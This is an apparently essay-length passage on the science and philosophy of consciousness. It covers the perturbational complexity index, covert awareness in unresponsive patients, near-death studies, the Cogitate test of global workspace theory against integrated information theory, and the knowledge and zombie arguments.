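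Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then tested 150 people who could say, at the time or on waking, whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 on the index separated every conscious state from every unconscious one. They chose the cutoff using these same people, so the perfect score overstates the method's accuracy a little. But 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, whom they had not used to set the cutoff, also scored above it. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports a similar result from an independent group, with 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients above the cutoff.

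There is also evidence that PCI tracks experience and not just responsiveness. In *Consciousness and complexity during unresponsiveness induced by propofol, xenon, and ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues anaesthetised 18 volunteers, six with each drug, until none of them responded. Those given propofol or xenon had low PCI and reported no experience on waking. Those given ketamine described vivid dreams, and their PCI had stayed in the waking range. PCI is also high during REM sleep, when people dream most vividly.

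PCI still depends on people's reports, because researchers needed those reports to learn which scores go with experience. It also reveals little about the deeper parts of the brain, since the pulse mainly excites its surface.

### Hidden awareness

Casarotto and colleagues found that nine of 43 vegetative patients scored above the cutoff, and in the independent study four of 11 did. These patients may have been conscious but unable to show it. Doctors can get more direct evidence by asking an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis, then to imagine visiting their home, and looking for the different patterns of brain activity that these tasks produce in healthy people. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* reports that about 10% of vegetative patients passed this test in the first large study.

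A larger study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, covers 353 adults at six centres, 241 of whom did not visibly respond to commands. Brain scans or EEG showed that 60 of these 241 (25%) were following commands mentally. Some of the 241 were minimally conscious, so this is not the rate for the vegetative state alone. Only 43 of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands passed the scan or EEG test, so a patient who fails it may well be aware.

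Following a command for half a minute or more requires a patient to understand it, remember it and keep trying. Most researchers take this as strong evidence of experience, although strictly it shows only access to information. Doctors discovered these patients' awareness by finding brain activity that a bedside examination could not detect, so the patients are not examples of a mind without a working brain.

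### Cortex or brainstem

Most researchers think experience depends on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In 2026 Marshall Devor and Mark Baron argued in the journal *The Neuroscientist* that raw feeling arises in the brainstem. As Dolan (2026) explains in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, they think the cortex supplies the particular things a person is aware of, while the brainstem supplies the basic sense of being there at all, which remains when you close your eyes and cover your ears.

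Part of their case is that surgeons rarely cause pain when they stimulate the cortex. Baron and Devor had already argued in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* that epileptic seizures seldom begin with pain and that damage to the cortex doesn't abolish pain the way one would expect. Dolan mentions a patient who could still feel pain after extensive damage to the areas that supposedly process it. Older surgical evidence also fits the proposal. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* notes that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper could remove large areas of cortex from awake patients without ending consciousness, while damage to the upper brainstem ended it at once.

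Other evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most or all of their cortex. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes how the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week in 2004 with five families of these children. The children giggled, played with toys and reacted emotionally to events around them, and Merker could not believe that they felt nothing.

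The philosopher Matthias Michel is not persuaded that children with hydranencephaly are conscious, because blindsight patients also respond to things without apparently experiencing them. Starr (2026) writes in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* that behaviour alone cannot establish subjective experience. Michel's comparison is limited, though, because the blindsight patient TN avoided obstacles without knowing it, which is very different from laughing and playing all week, as the children did. Some children with hydranencephaly also keep patches of cortex, which makes them a less clean test of whether consciousness requires a cortex.

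The argument from pain also has a weakness, because pain might depend on a pattern spread across many areas, which one electrode could not reproduce. Sgourdou (2022), in *The Consciousness of Pain*, defends the more usual view that pain depends on exchanges between the thalamus and the cortex. The anaesthesia experiments show that a spot in the brainstem can turn consciousness off, but not that this spot produces consciousness.

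Michel has said he would be less confident in his view if a person who had lost the feeling of pain through damage to the cortex regained it when researchers stimulated the brain beneath the cortex. Focused ultrasound can now reach these deeper structures without surgery, so researchers may be able to test this. The neuroscientist Anil Seth leans towards the cortical view but thinks the evidence does not settle the matter. Both sides agree that experience depends on the brain, and their disagreement matters most for deciding which animals and patients can feel.

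### What dependence does and does not show

These findings are good evidence that changes in the brain *cause* changes in experience, because researchers can make a face look distorted by switching on a current and normal again by switching it off, or stop experience by giving a drug. The psychiatrist Ralph Lewis writes in *The View From Inside* (2026) that disrupting brain circuits can radically alter any aspect of the mind. Alcohol, dementia and head injuries can change a person's judgement, memory and character as well as what they see and hear. Such changes count heavily against the idea that the brain only passes messages to a mind that does its own thinking.

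The evidence that consciousness depends on the brain does not show *how* it does. A pain might be a brain process, or it might be a separate effect linked to that process by a psychophysical law. Panpsychists can say that the brain organises simpler forms of experience already present in matter, and that brain damage disrupts this organisation.

The psychologist William James offered another possibility in *Human Immortality* (1898). He accepted that thought is a function of the brain but pointed out that a thing's function can be to transmit something as well as to produce it. A kettle produces steam, while coloured glass filters light that comes from elsewhere. The brain, like the glass, might transmit and shape a consciousness that exists independently of it. Brain damage would then change a person's experience, as a scratch on the glass changes the light passing through it.

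This theory fits every finding described so far, which is its main weakness. If any change in experience counts as a change in transmission, no result could tell against the theory. To be testable, it has to predict something that a producing brain would not do. There are at least two candidates:

- People could sometimes have experiences, and learn checkable facts, while their brains were inactive.
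- Experience could become richer when brain activity falls, because the filter is letting more through.

Studies of psychedelic drugs don't favour the filter view over emergence, although they once seemed to. *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies with psilocybin* (Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues, 2012) reports that the drug reduced blood flow and related signals in several brain areas in 30 volunteers, even though they had intense experiences. But less blood flow need not mean simpler activity. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine, LSD and psilocybin* (Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2017) reports that the brain's magnetic signals were more varied under these drugs than in normal waking. If consciousness emerges from the brain, we would expect unusual experience to come with unusual brain activity,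 as it did in these studies.

### A worked example

Bayes's theorem gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change our minds. We start with a probability for each view (the prior), multiply it by how likely the evidence would be if that view were true, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the evidence is that anaesthesia abolishes experience. All the inputs below are invented, and they show only how the reasoning works:

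| View | Prior | Chance of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.53 |
| Panpsychism | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.297 | 0.39 |
| Brain-independent mind | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.753, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of a brain-independent mind falls from 0.3 to about 0.08, because a mind that does not need a brain would probably survive a drug that acts on one. Emergence and panpsychism both become more probable, but the ratio between them stays at 4 to 3 because the evidence is equally likely on both views. A panpsychist expects the drug to break up whatever organisation makes a human mind, even if the particles keep some tiny experiences of their own.

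A follower of James could reject the 0.2 and say that an anaesthetic blocks transmission, so that the person experiences nothing until it wears off. If the chance of the evidence is then 0.99 on all three views, the posteriors equal the priors. The brain evidence no longer counts against the transmission theory, but the theory's supporters can't cite it in their favour either. A believer in emergence also can't multiply by 0.2 again for every anaesthetised patient, because a theory that explains the first case will usually explain the rest.

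### Experiences near death

Some people who survive a cardiac arrest describe leaving their body, moving towards a light or meeting dead relatives. If such an experience happened while the brain was inactive, it would support the transmission theory. The most useful studies are prospective, meaning researchers enrol patients at the time of the arrest rather than waiting for people with remarkable stories to come forward.

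Van Lommel, van Wees and colleagues (2001), in *Near-death experience in survivors of cardiac arrest*, followed 344 survivors in ten Dutch hospitals. Sixty-two of them (18%) reported a near-death experience. These patients had not been unconscious longer than the others, and the researchers argued that if lack of oxygen were the only cause, most of the patients should have had one. The psychologist Jason Braithwaite replied that people differ in how their brains respond to losing oxygen and in what they remember. He also pointed out that an EEG can look flat while activity continues deeper in the brain. The researchers did not record these patients' brain activity during the arrest, and an experience that seemed to happen then could have come just before it or during recovery.

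Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014) tried to solve the timing problem in *AWARE*, a study of 2,060 cardiac arrests. They put pictures on high shelves in hospital rooms, where only someone looking down from the ceiling could see them. Of the 140 survivors they interviewed, 101 completed the detailed questions, and two of these described seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. One man's account matched what had happened over several minutes. But both arrests took place in rooms without a shelf, so nobody could test whether either patient had seen anything from above. The man might have pieced his account together from sounds.

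In the follow-up, *AWAreness during REsuscitation II* (2023), Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues used a tablet to show patients pictures and headphones to play them the names of fruits. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 were interviewed. Of the 28 interviewed, 11 had memories that suggested some awareness, none could identify the pictures, and one identified the fruits. Some patients also showed nearly normal EEG activity as long as an hour into resuscitation, so the brain can be active during chest compressions even though the heart has stopped.

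The brain may even become more active for a time as it dies. *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations in the dying human brain* (Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2023) examined recordings from four patients, two of whom showed a burst of fast, coordinated activity after doctors withdrew their ventilators. Both had a history of seizures, and neither survived to report whether they experienced anything during the burst. Neuroscience News reported in April 2026 on a study suggesting that near-death experiences are an evolved response to physical collapse. The evidence for any one explanation is thin, but so far no patient in studies of near-death experiences has correctly identified a hidden picture. A correct identification would be the hardest result to explain by brain activity.

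### Lucidity shortly before death

A few people with severe dementia or other brain disease suddenly become clear-headed in their last hours or days. *Spontaneous remission of dementia before death* (Batthyány and Greyson, 2021) reports 124 such cases in people with dementia. In more than 80% of them, observers described a complete return of memory, orientation and speech. These figures don't show how often this happens, because people with a striking story are more likely to send one in. The descriptions of complete recovery are also uncertain, because few families test a dying relative's memory.

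Prospective evidence is scarce. In *Lightening up before death* (2009), Macleod observed 100 consecutive deaths in a hospice and recorded six such episodes. Most hospice patients don't have dementia, so we can learn little from this figure about episodes in people who do, which seem the most puzzling.

When a patient briefly recognises her daughter again and talks to her, some of the brain tissue she needs to remember her had probably survived but was not working properly. If disease had destroyed that tissue, remembering her would be very surprising. A change in chemistry or arousal might briefly restore the surviving tissue's function, although nobody has shown that this happens. But the patient is using her brain to move her mouth and understand the replies, so these episodes are not examples of a mind working without a brain. EEG recordings made before and during an episode would show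 whether the brain recovers along with the mind.

### Koch's case against production

Christof Koch, the neuroscientist who lost the bet with Chalmers, now doubts that the brain produces consciousness. *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* (Öz, 2026) describes the case he made at a symposium in Porto in April 2026. Koch accepts that injury, anaesthesia and stimulation can change or remove awareness. But he is drawn to analytic idealism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and the brain filters or shapes it, much as James proposed.

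Koch's main reason is that science has not solved the hard problem. He also notes that physicists have had to revise their picture of reality before, though he does not claim that quantum physics explains consciousness. Neuroscience News reports that he also considers near-death experiences and lucidity before death hard for materialists to explain. Some years ago, alone on a beach, he felt the boundary between himself and the world dissolve. He calls the experience "the most meaningful of my life" and says it changed his view of reality, but he does not offer it as scientific evidence.

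Lewis, who does not address Koch directly, gives the usual physicalist reply. People once thought that living things needed a special life force, but biologists eventually explained life without one. The neurologist Steven Novella, answering a defender of idealism in *What Is Consciousness?* (2012), describes the materialist position as the view that the mind is what the brain does. On this view, there is no separate consciousness for the brain to filter.

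Neither reply proves that the brain produces experience. The comparison with life shows that scientists have solved problems that looked hopeless, but experience might be a different kind of problem. But Koch's positive case is weaker than his criticism. Past revolutions in physics show that scientists can be wrong about fundamental things, not that they are wrong about this one, and the evidence from dying patients doesn't yet include a clear case of experience without brain activity. His strongest argument is that nobody has explained how the brain could produce experience. That doesn't favour idealism in particular, because an idealist who thinks a rat's mind is part of a universal mind also has to explain why a tiny dose of a drug in the brainstem can apparently make the rat unconscious.

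## Testing neural theories of consciousness against each other

The New York Times (2025) mentions a 2021 survey that found 29 neuroscientific theories about which brain processes go with experience. Researchers usually collect evidence for their own theory, which rarely eliminates anyone else's. In 2018 a group of scientists, later known as the Cogitate Consortium, began planning a study in which supporters of two rival theories, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, would agree in advance on what would count against each. Researchers presented the study's results in New York just before Koch conceded his bet with Chalmers.

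### From local processing to broadcast

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed workspace theory in the early 2000s. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, set out how the brain comes to broadcast information and so make it conscious. If a face appears on a screen, the process works roughly like this:

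1. Specialised circuits in the visual cortex analyse the image. Many such circuits work in parallel, and the person is not yet conscious of the face.
2. If the activity is strong enough, it sets off a sudden burst called ignition about 250 milliseconds after the face appears. The burst involves neurons with long connections, spread across the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain and parts of the parietal and temporal lobes.
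3. These neurons broadcast the information to other systems, so the person can name the face, remember it or decide to look away.

On this theory, the experience of the face is the broadcast. A person can miss the face because the signal is too weak or because the workspace is already busy with something else. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) lists the fact that some perception is all-or-nothing among the strongest evidence for the theory. When two targets flash in quick succession, people tend either to see the second one or to miss it completely, with little in between.

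The workspace need not stay active while a person keeps looking at the same face. Temporary changes in the connections between neurons could store the content without continued firing until the brain has to update it. When the face disappears, the stored content is out of date, so the workspace should ignite again if the person notices the change.

### From experience to physical systems

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. It starts from experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to have it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, begin with the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience of doubting. They then list five axioms, properties that they think every conceivable experience has. Each axiom is matched with a postulate, a requirement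 that a physical system must meet to be conscious:

| Axiom about experience | Postulate about the physical system |
|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for the one who has it. | The system must affect itself, and not only other things. |
| Information: it is this experience and no other. | Its present state must pick out a specific past state and a specific future state. |
| Integration: it is a whole. | Its power over itself must be more than that of separate parts. |
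| Exclusion: it has definite limits. | A definite set of units must make up the system, neither more nor fewer. |
| Composition: it has a structure. | Groups of units within the system must have causes and effects that overlap with one another. |

For example, a woman looking across her bedroom sees the left and right sides together (integration), and her view doesn't include the wall behind her head (exclusion).

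IIT therefore rests on first-person claims, though very general ones that readers can check. Albantakis and colleagues leave the sense of self, space and the flow of time out of the axioms because they can conceive of experiences without them, and because people have such experiences in dreams, in meditation and on drugs. The composition axiom does rule out an experience with no content, so it would be false if a meditator accurately reported one.

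The axioms are also less self-evident than the word "axiom" implies. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, find the exclusion axiom reasonable but not obvious from introspection. The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms, so someone could accept every axiom and still reject the theory. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation".

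### Phi in a system of two units

Phi (φ) measures how much a system's power to affect itself depends on the system working as a whole. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) calculate it in *System Integrated Information* by cutting the system at its weakest point and measuring how much of that power the cut removes.

Here is an invented example. Two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and both are on now. At every step A copies B without fail. B copies A three times out of four and does the opposite the rest of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

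1. Find the chance, p, that the units will be in their favoured next state, which here is both on. A is certain to be on and B has a 0.75 chance, so p = 0.75.
2. Cut a connection. The unit that has lost its input now behaves like a tossed coin. Find the new chance, q, that both units will be on.
3. Work out the loss, which is p × log₂(p / q).
4. Do this for every possible cut, and divide each loss by the number of connections cut. The lowest result marks the weakest point.

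| Cut | q | Loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From B to A | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.59 |

The weakest point is the unreliable connection from A to B, and cutting it loses 0.44. A matching calculation, which measures how well the present state identifies the previous one, also gives 0.44 here. When the two numbers differ, phi is the smaller. If A had no effect on B, cutting the connection would lose nothing, and phi would be zero. A system in which signals travel only one way therefore has zero phi as a whole, however elaborate it is.

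According to IIT, the conscious group among overlapping groups of units is the one with the highest phi. In a three-unit network analyzed by Albantakis and colleagues, one pair has a phi of 0.17, all three units together have 0.13, and one unit of the pair has 0.04 alone. By this rule, the pair is conscious and the trio is not. A separate number, capital Φ, is the sum of the integrated information in the pair's internal structure and corresponds to how much consciousness the pair has. The structure itself corresponds to what the experience is like.

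Very simple systems pass this test. In a network of eight units, Marshall and colleagues found that a single unit strongly connected to itself had a phi of 0.49 and qualified on its own. Barrett and colleagues conclude that IIT implies a form of panpsychism, with tiny conscious systems filling all of space. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, call the tiny systems in a brain "ontological dust" and deny that they are conscious in any meaningful way. They also think that a present-day computer could do everything a person does without experiencing anything, because on IIT consciousness depends on a system's physical organisation, not on what it does.

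Supporters of IIT expect phi to be highest towards the back of the human cortex, where neurons form grid-like networks. Workspace theory gives an essential role to the prefrontal cortex. This difference allowed researchers to test the theories against each other.

### The Cogitate experiment

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They recruited 256 people. They scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

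Participants watched a series of clear pictures, one at a time, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds each. The pictures showed faces, objects, letters or meaningless letter-like shapes, seen from the front or from one side. In each block of trials, participants had to spot two targets. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, the letters and shapes were irrelevant, which helped the researchers separate seeing a picture from responding to it. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people consciously saw the irrelevant pictures too.

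Supporters of the theories helped design the study and endorsed the predictions, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The researchers registered three predictions beforehand, with criteria for passing and failing:

| Question | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of experience? | The prefrontal cortex must carry it. | The back of the cortex carries it best, and adding prefrontal data does not help. |
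| How does the content last? | The prefrontal cortex ignites when a picture appears and again when it disappears. | Activity at the back of the cortex continues for as long as the experience. |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas specialised for faces or objects. | Early visual areas synchronise with those specialised areas throughout the experience. |

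The researchers used data from about a third of the fMRI and MEG participants to refine their methods and tested the predictions on the rest. After exclusions, the main results come from 73 people in fMRI scanners, 65 in MEG and around 30 with electrodes.

To address the question about location, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. They trained it on trials where faces and objects were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials where they were relevant. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With electrodes at the back of the cortex, the program's accuracy was above 95% for about as long as the picture stayed on the screen. With prefrontal electrodes, its accuracy was about 70%, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

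Workspace theory would pass only if the prefrontal cortex also carried information about which way a picture was facing. Electrodes at the back of the cortex revealed a face's orientation about 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The prefrontal electrodes revealed nothing about orientation, and the electrode data were five to nine times more likely if the prefrontal cortex carried no such information than if it did. MEG gave a prefrontal score of 35%, but signals from areas further back may have leaked in.

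As IIT predicted, adding prefrontal data did not improve the program's accuracy. This result is also compatible with workspace theory, because a broadcast repeats information without adding any. The high scores at the back of the cortex aren't strong evidence for IIT either, since almost any theory would predict that visual areas carry information about pictures. Ferrante and colleagues had not treated IIT's prediction as critical to the theory.

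Workspace theory did worst on its prediction about how the brain sustains an experience over time. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none responded both when it appeared and when it disappeared, as the theory predicted. The same analysis found this pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could have detected the pattern in the prefrontal cortex too. A more exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came earlier than predicted.

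IIT narrowly passed this test because information about whether the picture was a face or an object lasted the full 1.5 seconds the picture was shown. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, although the face was still visible. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Of the 53 that responded selectively to faces, eight did so. MEG supported neither theory's prediction about how content is maintained.

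IIT failed mainly on its prediction of lasting synchrony among visual areas. Early visual areas synchronised only briefly with areas specialised for faces and objects, and at lower frequencies than IIT predicted. Most of this synchrony came from both areas responding to the picture at once. The planned analysis found no support for workspace theory either. An exploratory analysis of whether signals grew and shrank together did find the link with the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory predicted, at about the right time, but again found no lasting link among the visual areas. The electrode evidence against IIT is limited, however, because this analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

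Scientific American called the result "effectively a draw", but the theories failed in different ways. Workspace theory has trouble explaining how an experience continues and how the prefrontal cortex could broadcast all the details of that experience. IIT lacks evidence for the lasting connections that are supposed to bind an experience together.

### What the experiment could not test

Participants consciously saw every picture, so the experiment could not compare brain activity with and without experience. A program that distinguishes faces from objects using brain activity may be detecting the brain's analysis of the picture rather than the person's experience of it. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they were trying to challenge two theories, not to find the neural correlate of consciousness. If a process is necessary for experience, it should occur when someone looks straight at a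 clear picture, and nobody can blame its absence on a faint stimulus. This is a good reason to take the theories' failed predictions seriously, but it makes their successful predictions much weaker evidence. Melloni and colleagues also planned an experiment in which some pictures would go unseen because participants' attention was drawn elsewhere.

The experiment also tested only where and when the theories predict brain activity, and did not measure phi. If the back of the cortex turned out to be the wrong place, supporters of IIT could say that phi is highest somewhere else. Supporters of workspace theory could similarly say that the workspace is in a different part of the brain.

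Other theories make some of the same predictions. Some higher-order theories, according to which a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it, also predict that the prefrontal cortex carries the content of visual experience. Recurrent processing theory, according to which feedback within the visual areas makes content conscious, also predicts that this content is found at the back of the cortex. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige therefore argue that the experiment tested a class of predictions more than it tested any one theory. This makes it harder to pick a winning theory, though a failed prediction still counts against every theory that makes it.

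### How the theorists have responded

Supporters of each theory published their own interpretations along with the results. Workspace theorists have since played down the missing response when a picture disappears. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) says the theory does not directly predict this response, because it should occur only if the person is aware of the change. The paper's co-authors include Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache.

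Melloni and colleagues had mentioned the same condition before the experiment, so workspace theorists did not invent it afterwards. But it is hard to believe that people looking straight at a large, clear picture did not notice it vanish, even though the task did not require them to. Ferrante and colleagues say the blank screen clearly changed what participants experienced, and that the workspace should have registered the change somehow.

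Gibbons and colleagues also say that the workspace actively maintains a content for as long as the person is conscious of it, whereas Melloni and colleagues had described silent storage between ignitions. The newer version would not require a response when the picture disappears, but it fits poorly with the finding that prefrontal information about the pictures lasted less than half a second.

Supporters of IIT have kept the prediction about synchrony and are testing it again. Gibbons and colleagues plan to record from individual neurons in macaques and mice while the animals see or hear clear stimuli. They also plan to interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the macaques and light that silences neurons in the mice. Workspace theory predicts that this will disrupt information about the stimulus in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain. IIT predicts that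 the information will remain there or in the sensory areas.

This is a better test of whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary, because it changes the brain instead of only recording from it. It still won't show whether the animals experience the information in their brains, because they cannot describe what they see. The researchers assume that the animals consciously perceive every stimulus. If information remains in a mouse's sensory cortex after its prefrontal cortex becomes inactive, workspace theorists can reply that the mouse no longer experiences anything.

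### Whether integrated information theory is science

In September 2023 an open letter signed by 124 researchers called IIT pseudoscience. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes its complaint that, according to IIT, an inactive grid of logic gates could be more conscious than a human. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, developed the case further. They argue that nobody could test IIT's central claims even in principle, for these reasons:

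- To calculate phi for a brain, one would have to consider every component at every scale of space and time. Even at a single scale, a system of just 20 units contains more than a million groups to compare.
- If an inactive grid has experience, nothing observable follows from it. Klincewicz and colleagues think that one might as well say that the grid has a soul.
- The perturbational complexity index (PCI) grew out of research on IIT but does not measure phi, and other theories also predict that brain activity becomes simpler in dreamless sleep.

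They also worry that treating IIT as established could influence decisions about abortion or unresponsive patients.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, reply that IIT accounts for experience in objective, testable terms and has decades of mathematical and empirical work behind it. They think the attack reveals a crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by the functions or computations the brain performs. According to the New York Times, they also wrote that the open letter "had much fervor and little fact". In Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and former student of Tononi, says he thinks it is unfair to single out IIT because no theory of consciousness has perfect brain scans to test it with.

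Hoel is right that other theories are hard to test, and the Cogitate experiment shows that researchers can derive wrong predictions from IIT. But those predictions depended on further assumptions about the brain. When the prediction about synchrony failed, supporters could question the assumptions and keep the claim that consciousness is integrated information. To test that claim directly, researchers would have to calculate phi for a real system.

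Barrett and colleagues, who include Anil Seth, find that phi cannot yet be calculated for a brain. The calculation is too large, and there are also problems with the formula, which requires the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. In a brain, what happens next often depends on earlier states as well. A neuron that fired a moment ago may respond differently from one that has been quiet for a while, so knowing only which neurons are firing now isn't enough to determine what they will do next. In such cases the formula gives no definite answer. It also requires a list of separate possible states, whereas a neuron's voltage varies continuously. Researchers have calculated phi for small model networks but never for a real physical system.

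Barrett and colleagues also object to calling measures such as PCI approximations to phi. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's because physicists can calculate how far apart their answers are. A country's economic output, by contrast, is a proxy for its standard of living, because the two are related but no formula connects them. PCI is a proxy too, so its success in unresponsive patients is good evidence that PCI works but only weak evidence for IIT.

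Even so, Barrett and colleagues think IIT is worth developing, and answer the objection about logic gates. An inactive grid might have a very high Φ, but it would experience only an empty space in which nothing ever changed. They suggest we should not call this a large amount of consciousness. Their reply makes the result less strange, but it departs from Albantakis and colleagues, who treat Φ as the quantity of consciousness.

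The critics are right that nobody has tested IIT's central claim. Whether anyone could test it depends on whether the formula can be repaired, and Barrett and colleagues take no position on that. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) had already discussed the charge of pseudoscience in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, and hoped that the field could learn something from the dispute. One lesson is to distinguish a strong version of IIT, on which experience is integrated information wherever it occurs, from a weak version, on which measures of integration help to explain conscious states in brains. Existing experiments can support the weak version, but they don't show that a logic gate has any experience.

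### What a confirmed theory would establish

If future experiments confirmed workspace theory in every detail, we would know that people are conscious of something when, and only when, the brain broadcasts it. Doctors might use this result to find out whether an unresponsive patient is aware, and anyone who thinks that consciousness emerges from the brain could say which activity it emerges from. Mudrik (2025) observes that many theories aim to separate the processes that come with experience from those that do not in this way. Fewer researchers have studied what makes one experience different from another.

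The result wouldn't settle what kind of emergence this is, because an identity theorist and Chalmers could both accept it. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that a theory of when information becomes widely available is about access, and that its success isn't direct evidence about phenomenal experience. To show that experience is weakly emergent, someone would also have to explain how to deduce it from the broadcast of information.

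IIT would explain more about what experiences are like. Its supporters argue, for example, that space feels extended because connected groups of units in the brain's grid-like networks overlap in the same pattern as regions of the visual field. If researchers found similar matches for colours and sounds, they might be able to predict from the brain's wiring how a new experience would feel. That would narrow the explanatory gap, although one could still ask why a network with that structure feels like anything at all.

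Supporters of IIT would not say that consciousness emerges from the brain. Tononi and Boly reject attempts to derive experience from physics and treat experience as what exists in the fullest sense. Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023) explain in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism* that the latest version of the theory makes consciousness primary and denies that the brain generates it. A physicalist could keep the mathematics but say that the physical structure comes first. Both sides would expect the same readings from every electrode and scanner, so choosing between them would take a philosophical argument.

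## Asking whether brain facts could ever explain experience

Brain damage, drugs and sleep all change experience. Whittenberger (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is a Soluble One*, thinks such evidence is too strong for anyone to take non-materialist views seriously. It is strong evidence that experience depends on the brain, but the main arguments against a neural explanation are compatible with that dependence.

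Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out three arguments against physicalism, each of which infers a gap in nature from a gap in our understanding. He reasons that if nobody could work out the facts about experience from the physical facts, the two must be different facts. A physicalist can answer that the gap in our understanding does not exist, that it will close, or that it is permanent but does not imply a gap in nature.

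### The colour scientist

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this eventually makes someone say "The sky is blue". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, her knowledge covers everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The argument runs:

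1. In the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she did not know before.
4. So some facts are not physical facts.

The argument depends on premise 3. Most people agree that seeing the tomato changes Mary somehow, but they disagree about whether she learns a new fact.

Jackson also imagined Fred, who consistently sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Scientists might discover an extra type of light-sensitive cell in his eyes and still want to know what the extra colour looks like. If the scientists could receive Fred's visual system through surgery, they would expect to find out. Chalmers mentions a real person in a position similar to Mary's, the Norwegian biologist Knut Nordby, who studied colour vision but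 had no working colour receptors.

Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he still thinks we may know little about the inner nature of the world. But he holds that what we do know about depends on the causes and relations that physical science describes, so he sees no reason to think that Mary learns anything new about how things are.

### The zombie argument

A zombie, in philosophy, is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a conscious person that has no experience at all. It winces when it stubs its toe and complains about the pain, and a scanner would show the same brain activity as in the original person, but it feels nothing. Chalmers does not believe that zombies exist, or that the laws of our world allow them. He argues:

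1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that we can imagine them without contradiction, even after careful thought.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, in the sense that God could have created them in a world with different laws.
3. If zombies are possible in this sense, the physical facts do not guarantee experience, so experience is something extra.
4. So physicalism is false.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018) cites a survey of philosophers in which 36% thought zombies conceivable but not possible, and 16% thought them inconceivable. Jackson preferred his own argument to the zombie argument because sincere people disagree about whether zombies are possible, and he saw little way to settle the disagreement except by counting how many people hold each view.

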